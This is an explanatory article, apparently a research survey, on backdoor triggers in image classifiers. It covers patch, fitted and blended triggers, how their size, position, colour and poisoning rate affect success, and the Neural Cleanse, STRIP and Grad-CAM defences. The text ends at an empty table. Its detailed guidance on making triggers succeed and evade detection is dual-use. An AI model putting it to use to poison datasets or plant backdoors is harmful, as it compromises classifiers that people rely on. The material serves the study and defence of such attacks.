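# Trigger Design for Backdoors in Image Classifiers

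## What a backdoor trigger is and how one is judged

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker places in such a program. Some papers call it a "trojan". The backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, so routine tests don't reveal the backdoor, but it returns a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small white square in one corner, a faint pattern over the whole picture, a slight warping of the picture or a real pair of sunglasses.

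*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier built to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign has a sticker on it.

### How poisoned images teach a second rule

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, long sequences of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The network takes an image as a grid of pixel values, computes a probability for each label, and predicts the label with the highest probability.

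The training program feeds the network a batch of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions stray from the given labels. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. After many passes through the data, the weights reflect whatever visual features predicted the labels. Poisoning depends on the lack of any check that these are the features a person would use.

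In the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker picks some training images, adds the trigger to each and changes their labels to the target label *t*. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the resulting training problem as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, t\big)$$

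Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, *x* for a clean image with its label *y*, and *x̃* for a poisoned image. The first sum falls as the network gets better at ordinary classification. In the second sum, pictures of a truck, a frog and a horse might all be labelled "airplane". The trigger is the only thing that these pictures share and that clean pictures of trucks, frogs and horses lack. A network can therefore reduce both sums by treating the trigger as evidence for "airplane" that outweighs everything else in the picture. It could also memorise the poisoned pictures one by one, but the backdoor would then fail on new images, so researchers test it on images the network has not seen. The loss function and the training code are the same as in honest training.

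Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored classifier as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only checks for the trigger, with a last step that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker poisons the training data to make a single set of weights learn both tasks.

### The trigger function and its two conditions

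The trigger function *T* is the rule that turns a clean image *x* into a triggered image *T(x)*. If the trigger is a 3×3 white square in the corner of a 32×32 image, *T* overwrites nine pixels and copies the other 1,015. A backdoored model *f* has to meet two conditions, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put on one line:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(x)) = t$$

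The first covers clean images and the second covers triggered ones. Real models satisfy both only most of the time, so papers report rates.

Some definitions are stricter. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) requires that *T(x)* lie within a small distance of *x* and that the model assign it to *t* with probability close to 1. The distance requirement suits faint patterns but poorly fits a sticker on a road sign or the colour of a car. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot always specify a distance measure under which a warped image is close to the original. The broader usage, as in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), includes patches, blended patterns, natural attributes and geometric transformations.

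### How triggers differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is also an image altered to make a classifier fail, but its small, calculated change works on an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that both attacks add a feature that the model treats as evidence for some class, but the maker of an adversarial example must analyse the model to find that feature, while the backdoor attacker introduces it during training. The backdoor attacker can therefore choose a trigger, such as a sticker, before the model exists.

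Another common distinction, the number of inputs a pattern works on, is less reliable. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that an adversarial perturbation is usually made for one input, whereas a single trigger can work on any input. But universal adversarial perturbations use one fixed pattern to fool a model with no backdoor on many images, and some backdoors use a different trigger for every image.

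Secrecy can also distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring adversarial example. The theoretical paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) observes that anyone can potentially exploit such an example, while its own backdoor requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and his associates hold. An ordinary visual trigger, such as a sticker, requires no key, so anyone who learns what it looks like can use it.

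### Labels and attackers

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the triggered training images the false target label, like the trucks marked "airplane" above, and anyone who inspects the data may notice. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, such as airplanes marked "airplane", so the labels are correct and pass inspection. But the network can learn to classify these images by their wings and fuselages, so it needs the trigger much less. Clean-label attacks therefore need extra techniques to make the network rely on the trigger.

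The other distinction concerns what the attacker controls. A data-only attacker can alter some of the training data but nothing else, for instance by publishing a poisoned dataset that someone else trains on. A training-control attacker runs the training and hands over the finished model, as a dishonest cloud service could. This attacker can also rewrite the loss function, change the training schedule, or adjust the trigger and the weights together. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind and a user whose only safeguard is to test the returned model on private images and reject it if its accuracy is too low. Guo and colleagues call the two cases partial and full control, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them data-poisoning and training-controllable attacks.

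Results for data-only attackers should not be ranked against results for training-control attackers. A trigger that reaches 99% success under a data-only attacker had to work through training code that the attacker never touched, while the same score under a training-control attacker may come more from a custom loss function than from the trigger. A data-only attacker must also get the poisoned images past a trainer who can look at them. The customer of a training-control attacker never sees the training images, so their appearance hardly matters.

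Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran ten attacks under the same protocol but declined to rank them by strength. Five only poison data, four also control the training, and one modifies a finished model without any training data. They warn that an attack with little access may appear stealthy simply because it failed to implant its backdoor. Wu and colleagues likewise blame mismatched settings for unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions in the field.

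### Success, accuracy and poisoning rates

Three percentages appear in nearly every paper. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model labels as the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model labels correctly. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered.

Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes. At a poisoning rate of 1% the attacker alters 500 of them. The test set holds 10,000 images, of which 1,000 already belong to the target class and drop out of the count. The tester adds the trigger to the remaining 9,000, and the model sends 8,910 to the target label:

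$$\text{ASR} = \frac{8{,}910}{9{,}000} = 99\%$$

Guo and colleagues leave out images from the target class, but the formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey averages over all test images. The difference is negligible when a backdoor works, but not when it fails completely. A perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would score 0% by Guo and colleagues' measure and 10% by the survey's formula, because the target-class images, a tenth of the test set, would receive the target label anyway.

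A poisoning rate also depends on its denominator. If the 500 altered images all come from the target class, as in clean-label poisoning, they make up 1% of the whole set but 10% of that class. A clean-label attacker can poison at most the entire target class, which is 1% of the whole set in CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 equal classes. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide the poisoned images by the clean ones instead of by the total, which turns 1% into 1.01% and 10% into 11.1%.

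Clean accuracy shows whether the first condition on *f* holds, but it rarely reveals the backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues trained a standard network (ResNet-18) on small photographs, its clean accuracy was 94.7%. With a patch trigger on 5% of the training images, clean accuracy was 94.5% and ASR was 100%.

### How visible the change is

To put a number on visibility, researchers compare each clean image with its triggered version. The four most common measures are these:

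- The largest pixel change (written ℓ∞) is the biggest difference at any single pixel value, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means black turned to white.
- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the average squared pixel difference (MSE) into decibels, as 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1, so that higher numbers mean closer images.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure region by region and equals 1 for identical images.
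- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a fixed, pretrained network and measures how far apart its internal responses lie, with 0 for identical images.

Which trigger counts as fainter can depend on the measure. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on 32×32 photographs, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.81 for a small patch and 0.19 for a pattern blended across the whole picture, which makes the patch far more conspicuous. But the patch was fainter by both PSNR (25.8 decibels, against 21.0 for the blend) and SSIM (0.956 against 0.784). If a paper reports only one measure, it may be the most flattering one. The scores also depend on which images are measured, since some attacks train on a faint version of the trigger and use a stronger one at test time. All four measures are calculated only from the pictures, so they don't detect any traces the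 backdoor leaves in the model's internal features or weights.

Image size affects the scores as well, and the usual test datasets are small:

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | Varies from about 15×15 to 250×250; usually resized to 32×32 |
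| Tiny-ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, 200 classes | 64×64, colour |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities, with attributes such as "smiling" | 178×218 when aligned; often resized to 64×64 |

A 3×3 square covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.2% of a Tiny-ImageNet image. Tajalli and colleagues tested one fixed-size patch that had a PSNR of 25.3 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 31.3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

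### Three demands that pull against each other

A trigger has to satisfy three demands. The network must learn it, inspectors must miss it, and it must survive whatever happens to an image on the way to the classifier, such as compression, resizing or a trip through a camera. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, fold the first two into one formula, in which the attacker minimises

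$$R_s + \lambda_1 R_b + \lambda_2 R_p$$

*R_s* is the error rate on clean images, *R_b* the rate at which triggered images fail to get the attacker's label, and *R_p* the rate at which a person or program detects the poisoned images. The two λs set the relative weight of these aims. The formula has no separate term for survival, though Guo and colleagues list it as its own requirement for triggers in the physical world.

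Making a trigger easy to learn conflicts with concealing it, because a faint trigger gives the model only a weak signal to learn from. The attacker can compensate by poisoning more images, but that leaves more for an inspector to find. On Tiny-ImageNet, Tajalli and colleagues tested BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture. Its ASR was 98.4% with 5% of the training images poisoned and 4.7% with 0.3% poisoned, even though the attacker controlled the training. At the lower rate, a plain visible patch still reached 94.0%, but a barely visible warp also reached 87.9%, so faintness alone does not determine ASR.

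Abad and colleagues describe the conflict between concealment and survival as an apparent contradiction. A concealed trigger changes an image only slightly. For the backdoor to withstand compression, roughly speaking, slight changes must never alter the model's answer. But then adding the trigger would not alter the answer either, and the backdoor could not work. They resolve this by requiring only that *most* slight changes leave the answer unchanged. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can change slightly in a great many directions, and the trigger needs only one that alters the answer.

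That argument applies less well to JPEG compression than to random noise. JPEG preferentially discards fine detail that people barely notice, and an attacker who wants to escape notice has good reason to hide the trigger in that detail.

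## Visible patches and stamps

The simplest trigger is a patch, a small block of fixed colours that covers part of the picture like a stamp. Two grids the size of the image describe it. The pattern *p* holds the patch's colours. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture at that point:

$$T(x) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The image is unchanged where *m* is 0 and completely hidden by the patch where *m* is 1. A value of 0.3 makes the patch 70% transparent. For an opaque 3×3 square, the mask is 1 at nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. Dunnett and colleagues call such a trigger local, static and replacing, because it changes a small area, looks the same in every image and overwrites the pixels beneath it.

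### BadNets

Gu and colleagues first experimented with a small, standard network that classified 99.5% of MNIST handwritten digits correctly when trained on clean data. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident.

The single-pixel attacks covered all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. For example, one network classified a marked 1 as a 5, and another classified a marked 1 as a 6. In the least successful attack, only 0.09% of marked images failed to get the attacker's label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell.

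They also ran an "all-to-all" attack, in which a marked digit receives the label of the next digit up. The pixel alone doesn't determine the label, so the network has to recognise the digit and then shift its label by one. On average, it failed to do this for only 0.56% of marked images.

Gu and colleagues then plotted the filters in the first layer of the all-to-all networks. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 5×5, that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, so the output is high where the pixels match the weights. Some of the filters appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger.

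In these digit experiments, the attacker controls training. For some pairs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to get the network to learn. The lowest poisoning rate they highlight is 10%, which is high by later standards.

Gu and colleagues' second experiment used a road-sign detector rather than a plain classifier. The detector searches a street photograph for regions that might contain a sign, then labels each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers pasted each trigger digitally near the bottom of a sign. They scaled it to the sign but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle.

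| Sticker | Stop signs labelled as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest detector) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The detector with the bomb trigger lost only 2.9 points of accuracy on average, but it lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed that something was wrong.

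To test the backdoor outside the dataset, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the backdoor can work on a photograph of a real sign, but a single photograph does not establish how often it works at other distances and angles or in different lighting.

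The sign detectors had no first-layer filters visibly devoted to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network may have used several layers to recognize them. They found three groups of neurons (the network's individual computing units) in the last convolutional layer, the last layer built from sliding filters, that became active only when a sticker was present.

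Retraining on clean signs from another country weakened the backdoor, but those neurons kept working. Gu and colleagues retrained the detector's final layers on clean Swedish signs, and the new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A Swedish detector built from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Why a fixed patch is easy to learn

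The formula for *T* explains most of this. Take a filter with weights *w* at a position that lies wholly inside the patch, and suppose *m* has the same value across the patch. The filter's output on a triggered image is

$$w \cdot T(x) = (1 - m)\,(w \cdot x) + m\,(w \cdot p)$$

For an opaque patch, *m* is 1 and the first term vanishes, leaving *w·p*, which is the same whatever the picture shows. No natural feature is as consistent. A cat's ear, for example, looks different depending on the pose, distance and light. During training, all the poisoned images push the filter's weights in much the same direction, and few clean images counteract this because few contain that exact block of pixels. With a transparent patch, the first term returns, so the picture's content interferes with the signal, and the patch's contribution shrinks.

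This account assumes that the network can form a new filter. But many developers take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, freeze most of its weights and retrain only its final layers. The existing filters then have to detect the patch, so its size and colour matter much more.

### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, measured these effects in the frozen setting. They used four pretrained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and enlarged the images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet to fit them. The attacker could alter images and labels but not the training. The patch was a square whose side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side. It was black, white or a randomly chosen green, and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The attacker poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the whole training set.

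The paper reports a total of 11,120 backdoored models, including five repetitions of each combination and two less visible triggers for comparison. That total matches the full grid, but the paper also reports that green patches were not run on MNIST, which would reduce the total to 9,920.

They conclude that the size of the patch matters more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is fairly even because the patch's area and the number of poisoned images each varied by a factor of four. For ResNet with a black patch in the bottom right corner and 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging the side from 6% to 8% raised ASR from 40% to more than 90%. For AlexNet on MNIST, ASR stayed near 10% at the two smaller sizes and reached as much as 80% at the largest. Their ASR formula also counts images from the target class, so a score near 10% on a ten-class dataset means the attack failed completely.

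No patch position worked best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked equally well in any corner but less well in the middle, where they compete with the digit or object. This difference disappeared at the largest patch size. On Tiny-ImageNet, patches worked in the middle but mostly scored around 0% in the corners. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny-ImageNet are less often centred.

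A patch's colour mattered because it affected how much the patch contrasted with the image. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST digit is nearly invisible against the black background, and it failed where a white one succeeded. Small black and white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images failed on every network except AlexNet, but green ones worked. In one GoogLeNet comparison, at the smallest patch size and lowest poisoning rate, switching from black to white raised ASR from 10% to almost 90%.

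A higher poisoning rate generally raised ASR and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The drop was below one percentage point in almost every case and about two points for ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

Freezing layers probably explains some of these results. When the researchers froze all of AlexNet except its last layer, ASR was close to 0%, and the backdoor worked only after they let the last three layers change. They suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, caused the failure, but they are not certain. Normalisation layers may also explain the difference, because the other three networks have them and the researchers left them free to change, while AlexNet has none. Although triggers failed in the corners of Tiny-ImageNet images, the dataset itself does not prevent a small patch from working, since Tajalli and colleagues' plain patch worked on it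 at an even lower poisoning rate.

### Patches fitted to a finished model

If a network's existing filters respond weakly to an arbitrary patch, an attacker can design one that activates them strongly. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, where the attacker has a trained model but none of its training data.

The attacker first fixes the mask, which sets the patch's shape and place, and picks a neuron in a middle layer with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the colours inside the mask to bring the neuron's output as close as possible to a high target value *v*:

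$$\min_{p} \; \big(v - f_n(p)\big)^2$$

Here *f_n(p)* is the output of neuron *n* when the network receives the patch *p* on an otherwise blank image. In a face-recognition network, the procedure raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107, while a poorly connected neuron stayed at 0.

The attacker still has to do some retraining to link the neuron to the target label. To replace the missing data, Liu, Ma and colleagues generated one artificial image per person by adjusting an average face until the network identified it confidently. They then retrained the later layers on these images with and without the patch, labeling the patched images with the target identity and the others with the correct identity.

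Their results on photographs of people the network had been trained to recognize show how the size, shape and transparency of such a patch affect its success. The original network identified 78% of these photographs correctly.

| Patch property | Value | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image | 4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| | 7% | 98.8% | 72.0% |
| | 10% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Transparency | 70% | 36.2% | 71.8% |
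| | 50% | 59.2% | 72.0% |
| | 30% | 86.8% | 71.7% |
| | 0% | 98.8% | 72.0% |
| Shape | Square | 86.8% | 71.7% |
| | Apple logo | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| | Watermark across the image | 59.1% | 74.8% |

ASR fell steadily as transparency increased, as expected from the formula for *T*. The smallest patch did worse on both measures. Liu, Ma and colleagues argue that when a trigger affects the neurons only weakly, retraining must enlarge many weights to amplify it, which also disturbs normal classification. They attribute the watermark's poor result to pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each region and so tends to lose a thinly spread pattern.

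Faces of strangers were much easier to redirect because the network did not strongly match them to any other identity. Even the 70% transparent patch succeeded on 91.0% of them.

### Position in networks that divide the image into tiles

A convolutional network slides its filters over the image, so a filter that matches the patch responds to it anywhere. The backdoor may still depend on the patch's position, because in networks like the one Gu and colleagues used for digits, the last layers have a separate weight for each location. Training on a patch in one corner strengthens only the weights for that corner.

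Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, tested whether a backdoor still works when its patch moves. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch in one position, then tried the patch in all 900 possible positions. The backdoor worked well only at the training position and failed when the patch shifted by a few pixels. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 10% over all positions.

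They compared this with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and converts each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Self-attention then updates every token with information from all the others, weighted by relevance. Their transformer divided a 224×224 image into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels, and the patch was the size of one tile. After training with an opaque patch in the centre, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.3% over all 196 tiles. With a faint patch, added to the picture instead of replacing part of it, the average was 79.8%.

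Patches trained in the centre worked much less well in the corners than elsewhere, and a faint patch trained in the top left corner worked only along its own row and column of tiles. Training a faint patch in two places instead of one raised the average by about ten points if both places were towards the interior, but training it in two corners gave an average of only 68.8%, lower than training it in the centre alone.

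The comparison is not quite equal, because Liu, Qiao and colleagues moved the patch one pixel at a time in the convolutional network but one tile at a time in the transformer. The patch therefore never straddled two tiles. A patch that exactly fills a tile produces the same token wherever it is placed, apart from the code that marks the tile's position. A patch that overlaps four tiles produces four different tokens, each mixed with the surrounding picture.

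Not every patch on a transformer works across positions. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues compared attacks on four datasets, a plain BadNets patch the size of a tile succeeded at least 97.8% of the time in its training position but averaged only 1% to 15% over all tiles. So tolerance to position must depend on the patch and the training as well as the architecture.

The PASTA attack deliberately trains the backdoor to work at different patch positions. The attacker, who controls training, places a faint patch in one of nine tiles of each poisoned image and alternates between adjusting the patch and the model. The attack success rate, averaged over all tiles, was between 97.7% and 99.99% on the four datasets. An earlier attack, BadViT, also exceeded 99.8% in the same comparison, so PASTA's main improvement is concealment.

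### Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest patch

A patch's regularity makes it easy to learn but also possible to find. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is a defence based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean model classify every kind of traffic sign as "yield" takes a large change to the image. If "yield" is the target of a patch backdoor, a change no bigger than the patch is enough.

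The defender needs the model and some clean images but no example of the trigger. For each label *t* in turn, an optimisation procedure looks for a mask and a pattern that send all the clean images to *t* while covering as little of the picture as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; L\big(f(T(x)),\, t\big) + \lambda \, |m|$$

The first term is the classification loss, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which for an opaque patch is the number of pixels covered. The procedure adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

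This gives one patch size *s* for each label, and the defender looks for a size far below the rest. The yardstick is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The anomaly index of label *t* is

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a label that needs only 16 pixels has an index of 84 / 14.8, or about 5.7. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

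Neural Cleanse tested six backdoored models, four with BadNets patches covering about 1% of the image and two from Trojaning Attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face-recognition model and one label in another.

The reconstructed BadNets patches appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals, though they were often smaller. For the Trojaning Attack models, the reconstructed patches were in a different place and at most a sixth of the original size. Those backdoors depend on a few neurons, and any pattern that activates those neurons will trigger the backdoor.

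An inexact copy of the patch can still help repair the model. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed patch to some clean training images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. In the traffic-sign classifier, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.7%.

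Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of every other class and that only a few labels are infected. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail:

- On traffic signs, a square larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out from the patches for honest labels.
- With more than 8 of the 43 sign labels infected, the unusual sizes became too common to count as outliers.
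- When nine separate patches led to the same label, one run found only one of them, though three rounds of search and repair brought all nine below 5% ASR.
- A trigger that affects only one source class required a separate search for every pair of labels, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes.

The search can also go wrong. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned, because clean models have universal adversarial perturbations too. On CIFAR-10 it produced a patch that looked like an airplane, which a model could reasonably classify as "airplane" without a backdoor. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs a version with an added penalty on ragged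 masks. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the success of such methods against fixed patches led attack researchers to prefer triggers that vary from image to image.

### STRIP: checking whether a prediction is too stable

STRIP examines incoming images one at a time while the model is in use, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger. The defender makes many copies of the incoming image, superimposes a different clean image on each and runs the blends through the model. If an ordinary picture of a frog is blended separately with pictures of a truck, a ship and a horse, the predictions vary from blend to blend. If the picture carries a patch that overrides everything else, the model keeps assigning the target label to the blends.

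Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, turns this into a score. For *N* blends, with *q* as the probability that the model gives to class *c* for blend *i*, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c} q_{i,c}\,\log_2 q_{i,c}$$

*H* is 0 when the model assigns all its probability to one class for every blend, and about 3.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The defender measures *H* on images known to be clean, sets a threshold near the lowest of those values and rejects any new image whose *H* is below the threshold.

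The method relies on the trigger surviving the blending and having the same effect in any picture. Blending may make a faint patch too weak to activate the backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack, the label depends on the digit as well as the pixel, so different overlays could produce different labels and the score would look normal.

### Grad-CAM: looking at where the evidence lies

Grad-CAM is a general tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues used to compare poisoned models with clean ones. It produces a heatmap of the regions that counted towards a chosen label. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some feature appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score *y* would change with each value in feature map *A^k*, and averages the result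 over the map to get a weight α_k. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

$$\text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

On a clean stop sign, the bright area of a saliency map should cover the sign's shape and lettering. When the model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, the bright area should shrink to the sticker, so a person can see at once that something is wrong.

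This works only if the trigger occupies a compact area that an observer wouldn't expect the model to rely on. It also requires an image that contains the trigger, since a backdoored model can produce ordinary heatmaps for clean images. The maps are also coarse. ResNet's final grid for a 224×224 image has 7×7 cells, so a patch on top of the object may be hard to distinguish from the object.

For transformers, defenders can inspect the self-attention weights instead. Earlier attacks on transformers maximised the attention that the patch received, which leaves a conspicuous hot spot. One defence that Liu, Qiao and colleagues describe covers the spot with a black patch. PASTA's training therefore penalises any difference between an image's attention maps with and without the trigger. By their own measure, this made the maps 18.68 times harder to distinguish than under the attacks they compared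 it with. On ImageNet, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 73.4%, against 77.3% for a clean model, a loss that an ordinary accuracy test could reveal.

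## Patterns blended or added across the whole image

If every value in a patch's mask is the same small number, the patch becomes a faint layer over the whole image. No single region looks wrong, and a defence that searches for a compact trigger will not find one. However, the network has to learn from a weaker signal at each pixel.

### Blending and adding

Blending mixes the picture *x* with a pattern *k* of the same size. The blend ratio *a* sets the pattern's share:

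$$T(x) = a\,k + (1-a)\,x$$

Addition leaves the picture at full strength and puts a signal *v* on top:

$$T(x) = x + v$$

If a pixel has the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), blending it with a pattern value of 200 at a ratio of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. Adding *v* = 20 also gives 120, but the two rules give different results for other pixel values. Blending leaves a pixel of 200 unchanged because it already matches the pattern, and lowers a pixel of 250 to 240. Addition raises them to 220 and 270, and the software has to reduce 270 to 255.

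Blending changes a pixel by *a*(*k* − *x*), which depends on the picture, and reduces the picture's own contrast. Addition changes every pixel by *v*, except where the result would fall outside the permitted range. A filter with weights *w* therefore responds to a blended image as it does to a transparent patch, with a weakened response to the picture plus a constant *a*(*w·k*). With addition, the filter keeps its full response to the picture, and the constant is *w·v*.

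### A cartoon and a noise pattern on 600,000 faces

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested blending on face recognition, using a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their attacker can only add images to the training set and knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data. They blended a pattern into *n* other faces, labeled them all as one randomly chosen person and added them to the training set.

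The two patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. A prediction counted toward the success rate only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter criterion than most.

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned images | ASR at test ratio 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| | | 230 | 48.0% | 91.8% | – |
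| | | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| | | 1,154 | 94.0% | 99.9% | – |
| | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| | | 230 | 58.7% | 95.7% | – |
| | | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | – |
| | | 1,154 | 94.2% | 99.99% | – |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| | | 230 | 8.7% | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| | | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| | | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
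| | | 230 | 5.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| | | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 99.97% |
| | | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

1,154 images are only about 0.2% of the dataset, and 115 are about 0.02%. The share is much larger within the target label. The average person in the dataset has fewer than 470 images, so 115 poisoned faces would make up about a fifth of the images under an average person's label. Chen and colleagues doubt that counting images per label would expose the attack, because the counts were already very uneven in the clean data.

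How visible a blended trigger is depends on the pattern as well as the blend ratio. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon is visible, like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. But the network learned the cartoon at a ratio of 0.02, where no pixel changes by more than about 5 levels out of 255.

Clean accuracy was 97.8% without poisoning and stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. It was lowest, at 95.6%, with the faintest cartoon and the largest number of poisoned images, 1,154. This is probably because almost unaltered faces of other people, all labelled with one name, are close to plain labelling errors.

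The ranking of the two patterns changed on VGG-Face, a pretrained network in which the researchers retrained only the last layer. The noise needed 11 poisoned images to reach 99.9%, while the cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 92.7%. The noise was blended at higher ratios in both training and testing, so the gap doesn't come from the patterns alone.

Chen and colleagues also ran a wrong-key test, in which they applied a different pattern from the one used in training and counted how many images of other people received the target label. None did, even without the 0.85 threshold, so the network had learned something more specific than "this face has something laid over it". But the test covers only the wrong patterns they chose. A deliberate search could still find a substitute, as Neural Cleanse did for some patches.

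More recent measurements confirm that blending works but show it losing to a patch when poisoned images are scarce. With 5% of the training images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR between 98.9% and 99.8% for blending on four datasets. At 0.3% the results were lower, especially on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Blended pattern, 0.3% poisoned | BadNets patch, 0.3% poisoned |
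|---|---|---|
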